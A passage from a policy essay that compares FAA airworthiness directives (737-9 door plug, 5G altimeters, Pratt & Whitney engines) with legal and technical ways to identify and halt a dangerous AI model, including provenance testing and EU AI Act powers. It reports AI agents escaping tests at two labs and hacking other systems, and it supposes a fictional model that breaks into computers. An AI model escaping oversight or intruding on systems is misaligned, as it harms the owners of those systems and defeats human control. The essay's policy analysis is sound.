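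The FAA put the number grounded at approximately 171, but when it published the directive it estimated that the rule affected 144 American-registered aircraft. The other 27 were probably foreign aircraft that fly to the United States. They are not the 27 exempt aircraft that Aviacionline counted, which were still flying. Fortune (2024) reported that the Panamanian airline Copa had suspended 21 of its 737-9s to comply, and that 215 of the model were in service worldwide. Subtracting the 27 exempt aircraft from 215 leaves about 188 with plugs, so the figure of 171 appears to leave out some aircraft abroad.

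The directive covered only aircraft that belonged to the named model and had the plug. The older 737-900ER has an identical plug but was not covered. On 21 January, the FAA (2024) recommended that airlines inspect those plugs visually. Some airlines had already done so and had "noted findings with bolts", according to the FAA's safety alert. It is strange that the FAA only recommended inspections for an identical part with some reported problems, when in 2025 it extended its MD-11 grounding to the DC-10 because of a merely similar structure.

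The FAA probably suspected Boeing's recent workmanship more than the design of the plug. It had opened an investigation into whether Boeing had failed to ensure that finished aircraft conformed to the approved design. Older aircraft with the same plug had flown for years and did not necessarily share a fault that the factory introduced later. The name "737-9" therefore served partly as a rough description of when Boeing had built the aircraft.

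### Six ways to change an AI model

An AI model has no fireproof plate, and changing a copy costs much less than rebuilding an aircraft. A developer may update the model without changing its name or telling anyone. Someone else may *fine-tune* a copy by training it further on new examples. A *quantised* copy stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A *merged* model combines the weights of several models. *Distillation* trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and the imitator may contain none of the original weights. A deployer may also give the model different instructions, or tools such as the ability to run code, without changing the weights.

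A regulator could try to identify the model by its product name, version label, a hash of its weights, the training run that produced it, or its measured behaviour, but none of these works in every case.

| Change | Product name | Version label | Hash of the weights | Original training run | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Still covered | Covered if the label stays the same | Missed | Covered if the update builds on the same run | Covered if the danger remains |
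| Fine-tuned copy | Missed if renamed | Missed if relabelled | Missed | Covered | Covered if the danger remains |
| Quantised copy | Missed if renamed | Missed if relabelled | Missed | Covered | Usually covered |
| Merged model | Usually missed | Usually missed | Missed | Covered if one ancestor is enough | Covered if the danger remains |
| Distilled model | Missed | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Covered if it learned the danger |
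| Same weights, new tools or instructions | Missed if sold under another name | Covered | Covered | Covered | Depends on the tools used in the test |

Product names are the weakest choice, because a product may use several models and share any of them with other products. A version label is more precise, but the developer decides when to change it. If a regulator halted version 4.2, the developer could release almost the same weights under the label 4.3. Boeing could not get a 737-9 back into the air by renaming it, because the FAA takes the name from a data sheet that the agency controls.

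A *cryptographic hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single digit in a file produces a completely different one. A website that hosts models could use a hash to find and remove every exact copy of a set of weights within minutes. But anyone who wanted to keep the model could evade the search by changing one weight imperceptibly. Even saving the file in another format would normally change its hash, and *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the changes that cannot substantially affect a model's behaviour. When a company runs the model on its own servers, outsiders can't calculate the hash.

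### The training run and the European threshold

A more durable identifier is the large *pre-training* run that gives a model its general abilities. Fine-tuned and quantised copies descend from that run whatever anyone calls them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, already use the run to decide what counts as one model. A model's lifecycle begins when the run starts and includes everything the developer then does to the model, before or after release, so a silent update does not create a new model. The Commission took this broad view because distillation, quantisation and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

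The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the model. That company becomes a *provider*, with a developer's legal duties for the modification, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the computation that trained the original as an indication of such a change.

If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much computation that was, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones, this is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For other models it is a third of 10²³. Suppose the original model is not in the advanced category and took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The threshold is then 3 × 10²⁴ operations for a company that knows this figure, but about 3.3 × 10²², some 90 times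 lower, for one that cannot even estimate it.

The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. Its *General FAQ* describes the circumstances as exceptional. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge objects that "significant change" is not specific enough.

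A more serious difficulty for a regulator trying to halt a dangerous model is that a change made with little computation can have a large effect. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that it is much harder to add skills or knowledge to a model than to remove them. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also learned, so fine-tuning with little computation could plausibly remove it. Quantisation can change behaviour too, but Pacchiardi and colleagues do not consider the amount of computation a meaningful measure of quantisation.

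Despite these objections, the threshold may still suit its intended purpose of deciding which company must document a model and manage its risks, but it would be a poor way to decide which copies to switch off. If someone took a dangerous model and added 40% more training, the result would have a new provider under the guidelines but might be just as dangerous. A regulator would do better to adopt the principle of section 39.15 and keep an altered copy covered until its owner shows that the alteration removed the danger.

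Unlike an altered aircraft, a fine-tuned model keeps no serial number, so the regulator would need another way to show where the model came from.

### Testing where a model came from

Researchers have developed tests for this, often called model fingerprinting or provenance testing. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test based on the observation that a derived model usually answers much like its parent. The test measures how similar two models' outputs are and compares the result with the similarity between unrelated models. It does not need access to the weights, so an investigator could use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

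They tried it on more than 600 models. Its *precision* was 90–95%, meaning that 5 to 10 of every 100 models it flagged as derived were not. Its *recall* was 80–90%, so it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 derived models. This would be very useful for choosing which companies to question, but much less satisfactory as the only evidence for shutting down a service, particularly if the company cannot answer first.

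The precision could also be considerably worse in a wide search, because it depends on what share of the tested models are derived from the dangerous one. A search might cover 10,000 models, of which only 100 are derived. If the test finds 85 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce 99 false matches, more than the number of correct ones.

The models in the study had between 30 million and 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have, and it isn't clear that the error rates would be the same for those larger models. Nikolić and colleagues tested real models whose makers mostly had little reason to disguise them, but after an order to stop, some owners would have a strong reason to retrain a copy until its answers no longer resembled the original's.

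Merged models are another problem because many tests look for a single parent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that produces a set of likely ancestors. The user chooses a confidence level in advance, and the set is guaranteed to contain every true ancestor among the candidates with at least that probability. At 95%, up to one set in twenty could omit an ancestor. The guarantee does not limit how many unrelated models the set includes, although the sets stayed small in experiments on 455 models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. A regulator could use such a set to find out whether a merged model contains part of the dangerous one, but would still have to decide whether a small part is enough.

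### Measured behaviour

A regulator might avoid the question of ancestry by comparing how two models behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues studied this for the European Commission's research service and concluded that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of where an altered model becomes a different one. They proposed two ways to measure the change and left the thresholds to policymakers.

The measure that they prefer compares the models' ability levels in four broad areas and adds up the differences:

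*distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|*

If a model's levels go from 5, 5, 4 and 3 to 5, 5, 4 and 5, the distance is 2. When successive modifications move each ability in the same direction, their distances add up, so a company could not hide a large change by making it in small steps.

The other measure compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer on a multiple-choice test, and corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

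*similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

A score of 1 means the two models agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would. If the observed agreement is 0.8 and the expected agreement is 0.6, the similarity is 0.5.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first measure because they want to know whether a general model has changed broadly. A safety regulator usually has a narrower concern. If fine-tuning removes a model's refusals but leaves its abilities alone, the distance by the first measure is zero, even though the model has become more dangerous. They recognise that a model's tendencies can change in this way, but leave measuring them to later work. Comparing answers would be more useful to a regulator, who can choose questions about the danger that prompted the directive.

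A regulator could go further and cover every model that fails a particular safety test, whatever its origin. This is the only approach that reliably covers a distilled model that has inherited the dangerous behavior. But it would also cover competitors' models that nobody had investigated, and deployers would have to run the test to find out whether the rule applied to them. The FAA names a product and then describes what is wrong with it, rather than grounding "any aircraft whose door panel might come off", so an owner can tell from a plate and a quick look at the cabin whether the aircraft is grounded.

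### Tools and instructions

The wording of the 737-9 directive helps most when the weights stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better instructions or added tools as changes to the model, though they accept that these can improve its performance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that using a system for a new purpose can move it into a higher risk category under the Act. The same weights may therefore be harmless in one service and dangerous in another.

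Suppose a model breaks into other computers, but only when it can run code. A regulator could limit its directive to that model "with a code-running tool enabled", just as the FAA limited its directive to 737-9s with a door plug installed. A company that used the model only to summarise documents could keep using it, just as flydubai could keep flying. But a deployer can enable a tool in seconds and disable it again before an inspection, whereas replacing a door plug takes mechanics and leaves a maintenance record. The directive would be much easier to enforce if deployers had to keep logs of the tools they enabled.

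### Two draft statements

Imagine that this dangerous model is Larch 4, which a fictional company called Larch AI has released with open weights. A cautious lawyer might draft the applicability statement like this:

> This directive applies to Larch AI model Larch 4, version 4.2, with the weights whose hash appears in Appendix A.

This draft clearly identifies the file it covers, but it misses nearly every altered copy. A fine-tuned or quantised Larch 4 has a different hash, and so does a merged model that contains it. Larch AI could keep its own service running by changing the weights slightly, and a deployer could escape the directive by saving the file in another format. Adding the rule in section 39.15 would not obviously help, because that rule keeps a product covered after it is altered only if the directive already identifies it, and here the hash is part of the identification. The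 draft also stops companies that use the exact file without tools, although their copies can't run code.

After seeing how easily people avoided that version, the regulator might try again:

> This directive applies to Larch 4, to any AI model derived from it in whole or in part, and to any AI model trained on its outputs.

This covers all the altered copies, including those whose owners have already removed the danger. That is defensible if the owners can apply for an exemption, as they can under section 39.17. The last clause is the main problem. People post text from AI models online, and developers collect online text to train new ones, so a later model from an unrelated company could easily have learned from a few pages that Larch 4 wrote. Its developer might have no way of knowing. The clause would also halt a small email-sorting program trained on examples labelled by Larch 4, even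 though the program cannot break into anything.

The second draft is broad, but it would still not cover a competitor's model that had developed the same dangerous behaviour independently, much as the 737-9 directive did not cover the 737-900ER.

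## Directives on engines and parts, and the case of foundation models

The FAA limited its door-plug directive to one model, but for other faults it has issued directives covering every aircraft that contains the affected part. It can do so because section 39.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists engines, propellers and appliances as products alongside aircraft. An appliance, roughly an instrument or piece of equipment used to operate an aircraft, can be the subject of a directive even though, unlike an engine or propeller, it has no type certificate of its own.

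A directive on an engine binds everyone who operates an aircraft with that engine, regardless of who built the aircraft. The directive on Airmotive's cylinders, for example, applied to both single-engine and twin-engine aircraft. A finding about one part can therefore affect far more aircraft than a finding about one aircraft model, including many that have never had trouble with that part.

### Radio altimeters and 5G

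A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. Automatic landing systems and pilots landing in fog depend on it. Radio altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission opened the nearby band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to 5G mobile networks, and that October the aviation standards body RTCA reported a "major risk" of harmful interference.

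The FAA acted on 7 December 2021, four weeks before it expected the networks to start. Its *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2021) covered every transport and commuter aeroplane with a radio altimeter, an estimated 6,834 of them on the American register. It included a non-exhaustive list of 19 manufacturers. Legally, the directive applied to the aeroplanes rather than to the altimeter as an appliance, probably because the remedy was a new page in each aeroplane's flight manual.

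That page banned automatic landings and several kinds of low-visibility approach, but only at airports that the FAA listed in notices to pilots. An aeroplane could still land at those airports in clear weather. Adding the page took an hour and cost $85 per aeroplane, or $580,890 for the whole fleet. The FAA said there might be other costs, which it could not estimate. Diverted and cancelled flights could easily have cost more than adding the page.

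New transmitters on the ground made the altimeters unreliable, although the altimeters themselves worked as well as they had a year earlier. A product can therefore develop an unsafe condition without anyone altering it. The FAA's reason for skipping public comment was less convincing. The agency cited the January start date, but the RTCA report was already 14 months old, and an airline could have argued that there had been plenty of time to collect comments.

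The FAA eased the restrictions by clearing particular combinations of altimeter and aircraft for particular runways, according to its testimony to Congress. Had the wireless companies launched on 5 January 2022 as planned, none of the 88 most affected airports would have been open to low-visibility landings. The companies postponed their launch to 19 January and agreed to switch off or adjust transmitters near 50 airports for six months. On 16 January the FAA cleared two altimeter models, which let an estimated 45% of the American commercial fleet make low-visibility landings at many of the affected airports. The share rose to 62% on 19 January with five models cleared, and to 78% the next day with 13. By 27 January it was about 90%.

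The effect of interference depended on the aircraft, because different models use the altimeter's readings for different things. On a Boeing 787, interference could stop the engines and brakes from switching to landing mode, so the aircraft might run off the end of a wet runway. The FAA therefore added separate directives for several Boeing models.

| Aircraft | Announced in 2022 | Requirement where 5G could interfere | American aircraft | Worldwide |
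|---|---|---|---|---|
| 787 | 14 January | Extra precautions on wet or snowy runways | 137 | 1,010 |
| 777 and 747-8 | 25 January | No landing | 336 | 1,714 |
| 737 MAX | 27 January | Revised landing requirements | 177 | 657 |
| 757 and 767 | 14 February | Revised landing requirements | 1,138 | 1,984 |
| Certain other 737s | 23 February | Revised landing requirements | 2,442 | 8,342 |

None of these rules applied at airports where the FAA had found the aircraft's altimeter reliable.

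By 2023 the wireless companies were about to cover most of the country, and the FAA decided that its monthly lists of safe runways would become "untenable". The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2023) replaced the airport-by-airport system with a single test of whether an aeroplane's altimeter could tolerate a set level of interference. After 30 June 2023, only aeroplanes that passed could make the restricted landings in the contiguous United States, and airlines had to modify the rest by 1 February 2024 to keep flying them there.

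### The geared turbofan

Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan engines power the Airbus A320neo and A220 and the newer Embraer regional jets. Some of their fast-spinning disks and hubs are made from powdered metal, and contamination in the powder can start a crack. If a disk bursts, pieces can tear through the engine casing and into the aircraft.

The first failure was in an older engine, the V2500, when a disk burst on an Airbus A321 on 18 March 2020. The FAA issued an emergency directive three days later. The manufacturer then found geared turbofan disks with the same kind of flaw, and the FAA issued directives on them in 2021 and 2022. On 24 December 2022, a compressor rotor in an A320neo's engine broke apart, and the crew abandoned the take-off. The earlier directives had covered turbine disks, so they would not have prevented this failure.

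Pratt & Whitney reviewed its production records and concluded that some turbine hubs could fail much earlier than it had thought. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2023) gave airlines 30 days to inspect those hubs with ultrasound. The FAA skipped public comment even though the failed take-off had happened eight months earlier. It had a stronger justification than in the altimeter case, because the new analysis was only weeks old. The directive identified the hubs by serial number and affected just 20 engines on American aircraft.

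Aviation Week's *Revamped PW1100G Inspection Timing Could Ground 650 A320neos In Early 2024* reported that 137 engines had to be removed from aircraft by the end of September 2023. They were part of a plan to remove 600 to 700 engines over two years, in addition to about 500 already due for overhaul.

The following spring, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2024) went much further, covering 430 engines on American aircraft and five kinds of rotating part. Airlines had 100 flights, or about a month, to remove any part already past its new limit. Other parts could stay until they reached the limit or the engine next went to the workshop. Vietnam Airlines asked for more time for engines only slightly over the limit, but the FAA refused. The FAA's estimates for inspections and replacement parts add up to about $152 million, some of which the manufacturer's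 warranty might cover.

This time the FAA took comments first, and they improved the rule. Eleven of the 14 commenters asked it to exempt parts made from powder produced before November 2015 or after September 2021, and it agreed. *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2024), the FAA's companion rule for the A220 and Embraer engines, lowered the estimated number of American engines from 430 to 121 after Pratt & Whitney corrected it. An agency is likely to make mistakes like these in an emergency rule, when nobody outside has checked the draft.

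#### How many aircraft stopped flying

Hundreds of aircraft were grounded even though the FAA never ordered the whole fleet to stop flying. An inspection takes about 80 hours of work, but Aviation Week's *RTX Removal Program To Address GTF Problems* reported that each engine would be out of use for 250 to 300 days because repair shops were already full. RTX, Pratt & Whitney's parent company, expected an average of 350 A320neo-family aircraft to be grounded from 2024 to 2026, with a peak of 600 to 650 in early 2024. That peak was nearly half of the 1,360 then in service, according to Airline Weekly's *Airbus A320neo Pratt Engine Issues to Ground 650 Planes Next Year* (2023).

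The number of parked aircraft peaked about a year later than RTX had forecast. IATA, the airlines' trade association, puts the peak at 648 aircraft in March 2025, or 28% of all those with geared turbofans (*Urgent action needed to ease engine MRO bottlenecks*). The percentage is lower than RTX's forecast implied because it includes the A220 and Embraer jets, and probably also because the fleet had grown. Aviation Week's *Pratt & Whitney Sees High-Single-Digit MRO Growth This Year* gives a higher count of about 760, but some of those aircraft were idle for unrelated reasons.

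The directives were not the only cause. IATA and Emerton's *Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026) also cites immature engine designs and a rapid increase in deliveries. Groundings fell by 25% in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026). Air New Zealand, which at one point had up to a fifth of its fleet grounded, had leased extra aircraft and engines and expected to need another 12 to 18 months to eliminate the cost.

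A gradual deadline therefore gives operators less protection than it appears to. If an operator needs a replacement part and none is available, a deadline of 100 flights grounds the aircraft after 100 flights.

### The part or the combination

A burst disk is dangerous in any aircraft, so it made sense for the FAA to act on the part wherever airlines used it. The effect of a wrong altimeter reading, however, depends on which systems receive it. The FAA started with every aeroplane that had an altimeter and then worked out which combinations were safe.

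The FAA was right to ground the 737 MAX as a model, because the fault would have been hard to locate in any one part. It lay in how MCAS responded to a false sensor reading, and older 737s did not have MCAS. A directive against the sensor would have burdened any other aircraft that used it, and MCAS would still have acted on the next false reading.

Sometimes the FAA has to deal with an engine and an aircraft together. For instance, it requires stronger engine housings on Boeing 777s with Pratt & Whitney engines. Aviation Week's *FAA Extends Deadline For Pratt-Powered 777 Mods* reports that airlines now have until 2033 to fit them.

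When the FAA does not yet know how far a fault extends, it can write a rule so broad that it stops aircraft that were never in danger, or so narrow that it leaves dangerous aircraft flying. It started with a broad altimeter directive and made it more precise within weeks. It started the powder-metal directives with one engine family and kept expanding them, and an engine failed during that time. In April 2026, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Engines* (2026) extended the inspections to the PW2000, another older family, because of the same A320neo failure more than three years earlier.

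Broad rules are easier to defend when they cost little. A ban of a few weeks on some landings in fog cost much less than removing every Pratt & Whitney disk made from powdered metal would have.

### Does a foundation model resemble an engine?

The case for halting a foundation model the way the FAA halts an engine holds only if many services share the model, a flaw in the model passes to those services, and stopping the model stops them.

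#### Many services share one model

This is true of the most popular models, as outages show. On 10 June 2025 a fault at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT for hours, along with the interface through which other companies' products use OpenAI's models. Such an outage shows dependence on one company's servers, but because those servers run several models, it does not show how many services depend on a particular set of weights.

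A regulator would find that hard to discover. The FAA could estimate that its altimeter rule covered 6,834 aeroplanes because it keeps a register of them. No similar register lists the services that use a given AI model. A developer knows its own customers, but some of them resell access, and nobody has a complete list of who has downloaded an open-weight model.

#### A flaw in the model passes to the services

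The theory behind this premise is usually called algorithmic monoculture, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises its main results. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that each company may benefit from adopting the same scoring system, while society does worse than it would with several noisier but independent ones, because the companies all make the same mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues later measured how often systems with shared components fail the same people, and their results support the idea that sharing a model makes these overlapping failures worse.

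In hiring, for example, an applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software can try elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same software, the applicant may be rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a job market in which firms screen résumés with either the same language model or different ones.

If different models also make the same mistakes, a directive on one model could be too narrow, as the first powder-metal directive was. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper lists overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. It includes the caveat that some of the answers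 may have leaked into the training data.

These correlations sound alarming, but the way the study measures errors makes them hard to interpret. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose that half the questions resolve as "yes", and that two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the truth, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Their errors would still be strongly correlated:

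*correlation = variance of outcomes ÷ (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8*

A correlation of 0.8 is therefore not enough to establish a shared flaw, although real models do better than random guessing and so do not behave this way. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what the analyst thinks independent models would do, and on which models and questions the analyst includes. It finds that estimates of monoculture "can virtually disappear" when those choices change.

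The evidence that different models share flaws is therefore weaker than it looks. The premise doesn't require them to, because services that run the same weights start with the same flaws. Whether those flaws cause harm depends on the service, much as a bad altimeter reading had different effects on different Boeing aircraft.

#### Stopping the model stops the services

A developer can make this true in minutes for a model that runs only on its own servers. It is much less true of open-weight models, because the developer cannot control the copies other people hold.

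A developer may withdraw a model from one product and leave it running in others. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. Other companies could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface the whole time. An order to stop a model would have to cover every way people can access it.

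Many services could also switch to another model more easily than an airline can replace a faulty engine, and some already have a backup for outages. Switching would greatly reduce the disruption from a halt, but the backup may need different instructions and may fail in untested ways. If thousands of services switched on the same day, the remaining developers might not have enough computing capacity, and the halt would then spread to services whose own models had no fault. Repair shops for the geared turbofan engine had a similar shortage of capacity.

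### Hospitals, utilities and the cost of a halt

Suppose a widely used model has the same flaw as the fictional Larch 4 and can break into other computers if allowed to run code. A hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes and an electricity company uses it to forecast demand, but neither lets it run code. A halt that covered every use would stop them both, although neither had done anything dangerous.

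The objection has more force for AI than for aircraft. Grounding an aircraft delays passengers and loses the airline money, but an aircraft in a hangar endangers nobody. A hospital that suddenly loses an AI model it relies on may treat patients more slowly or make mistakes, especially if its staff no longer remember how they worked without it. A regulator would therefore need to consider the danger of switching a model off as well as the danger of leaving it on.

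A regulator should still act on a whole model in some cases. The altimeter directive covered nearly every airliner in the country but grounded none of them, because it restricted only the few landings in which a wrong reading could kill people. Similarly, a directive limited to copies with a code-running tool would let the hospital carry on summarising notes.

Approved alternatives would help with harder cases. If the hospital does need the model to run code to analyse scans, it could ask the regulator to accept a version without internet access, just as an aircraft owner can ask the FAA to approve another way of dealing with a fault. Reviewing each hospital separately would take far too long, but the regulator could approve a standard setup that thousands of hospitals could copy. The FAA did something similar when it approved altimeter models instead of individual aeroplanes, and its first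 two approvals covered almost half the commercial fleet.

Deadlines can also vary with the risk. The electricity company might have a month to replace the model, while a service that gives the model free access to the internet has an hour. The geared turbofan case shows that a regulator should first check that a replacement will be available, because a month is of little use if the company cannot find another model that works.

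All these measures require information. The FAA knew which altimeters each type of aeroplane carried, the makers sent it test results, and the wireless companies told it where their transmitters were. The wireless companies also delayed their launch by two weeks, which gave the FAA time to approve the first altimeters. An AI regulator might have none of this information or time on the day it learned of a danger, and some deployers would have reason to describe their uses as safer than they were.

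Restricting uses would also do little good if the danger did not depend on the authorised use. A model that any customer could get to explain how to make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if most customers only used it to summarise documents. The regulator would then have to restrict who could access the model. It might, for example, let hospital staff keep access through an isolated system while cutting off the public.

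A complete halt is therefore easiest to justify when the model is dangerous in nearly every use, like a disk that might burst, or when the regulator cannot yet tell the dangerous uses from the safe ones and leaving the model in use while it finds out would probably do more harm than halting it. The second case is much harder to judge, and a halt on that basis should be short and begin to loosen as soon as the first safe uses are clear.

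Graded restrictions can last for years, and they are hard to track even with a register. In June 2026 the FAA restricted landings in Canada by aeroplanes with vulnerable altimeters, because Canada was about to relax its limits on 5G. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 American aeroplanes still need a filter or a new altimeter, at a total cost of up to $50 million. That estimate dates from 2023, and the FAA acknowledges that it has no definitive data on how many of those aeroplanes have been modified since.

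## Existing legal powers to stop an AI model

No regulator can issue an airworthiness directive against an AI model, but several governments have other powers that could stop one, and some have used them. An emergency directive takes effect immediately, rests on a finding that the FAA must state, binds a known group of people, and allows for review afterwards. Measured against those four features, the existing powers look like this:

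| Power | Immediate effect | What the government must find | Whom it binds | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request to withdraw a model | Only in urgent cases | That withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | The model's provider | Court of Justice |
| EU interim measure | Yes | An apparent breach of the AI Act and an urgent risk of serious damage | The model's provider | The Commission, then the Court of Justice |
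| Data protection order | Yes, in urgent cases | An apparent breach of privacy law | The company processing the data | National courts |
| National network block | Yes | Usually, prohibited content | Internet providers | Depends on the country |
| US export controls | Yes | A national security or foreign policy reason | Whoever gives foreigners access | Very limited |
| US consumer protection order | Only if a judge grants an injunction | An unfair or deceptive practice | The company in the case | Federal courts |

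### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing a power designed to stop an AI model. It covers *general-purpose AI models*, which include most foundation models, and puts the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of supervising them. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

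The AI Office will normally want to examine a model before acting against it. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office is investigating a "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and lets the Commission demand the model's weights and any access that the provider's own employees have. In principle, this makes the Commission less dependent on the developer's account than the FAA often is on a manufacturer's.

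In practice, it also needs people who can use the access. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) considers the office significantly under-resourced and adds that outside experts qualified to assess the most advanced models are even scarcer.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission must evaluate a model before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, but the text does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal. A court might well expect one anyway, since it would be odd for the more drastic measure to need less preparation.

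Although Article 93 of the EU AI Act uses the word "request", a provider that refuses can be fined. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Unlike the FAA's penalties, which grow with every flight, this fine is capped, so a very rich developer could pay it and keep its model on the market unless the Commission opened a second case.

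#### How fast the Commission can act

*Article 94*, as reproduced by Prighter, gives model providers the same procedural rights that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) gives makers of ordinary products. The authority must state the "exact grounds" for a measure and give the company at least 10 working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. This protects companies better than section 46105(c), which does not require the FAA to reconsider an emergency order.

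Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation adds a faster power. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

That requirement is the main difference from aviation. The FAA can ground an aircraft whose maker has followed every rule, as it did with the DC-10, whereas the Commission has to identify a rule that the provider seems to have broken. A newly discovered danger that nobody could reasonably have foreseen might not count as a breach. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so until then the Commission may have no infringement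 to act on, however dangerous one of those models proves to be.

A provider could also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. Neither mentions interim measures. American airports won a similar argument against the TSA in *City of Billings*. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 of the Act already lets it have a model withdrawn, so an interim measure only lets it do so sooner. But Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission "order" a withdrawal, which goes further than the power to "request" one under Article 93. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for disobeying an interim measure, because Article 101 of the Act lists failure to comply with measures requested under Article 93 as a ground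 for fines but does not mention interim measures.

The Commission could avoid much of this uncertainty by making an urgent request under Article 93 instead. Mishcon's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, so a provider could challenge the decision there in either case.

The Commission's record in competition law suggests that interim measures can take months. It opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and ordered interim measures on 9 June 2026, a timetable that Steptoe, a law firm, describes as rapid. Before the order, the Commission sent Meta two formal statements of its objections (European Commission, 2026). It could skip that step in an emergency under the AI Act, so six months is a poor guide to how long an emergency order would take, but no Commission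 official has yet had to make such a decision in a day.

### Whether the Act covers testing

The first cases under these powers concern AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission was already talking to both companies in July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By early September it had sent its first formal requests for information to selected developers (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). It became known in October that both companies had received requests. They had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

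Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not ordered either company to withdraw a model.

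Article 2(8) is probably the companies' strongest defence, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers escaped models.

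Scannell's reading of Article 2(8) is better, because the exclusion depends on whether a model has been put on the market or into service, not on whether it has affected anyone. The same paragraph says the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

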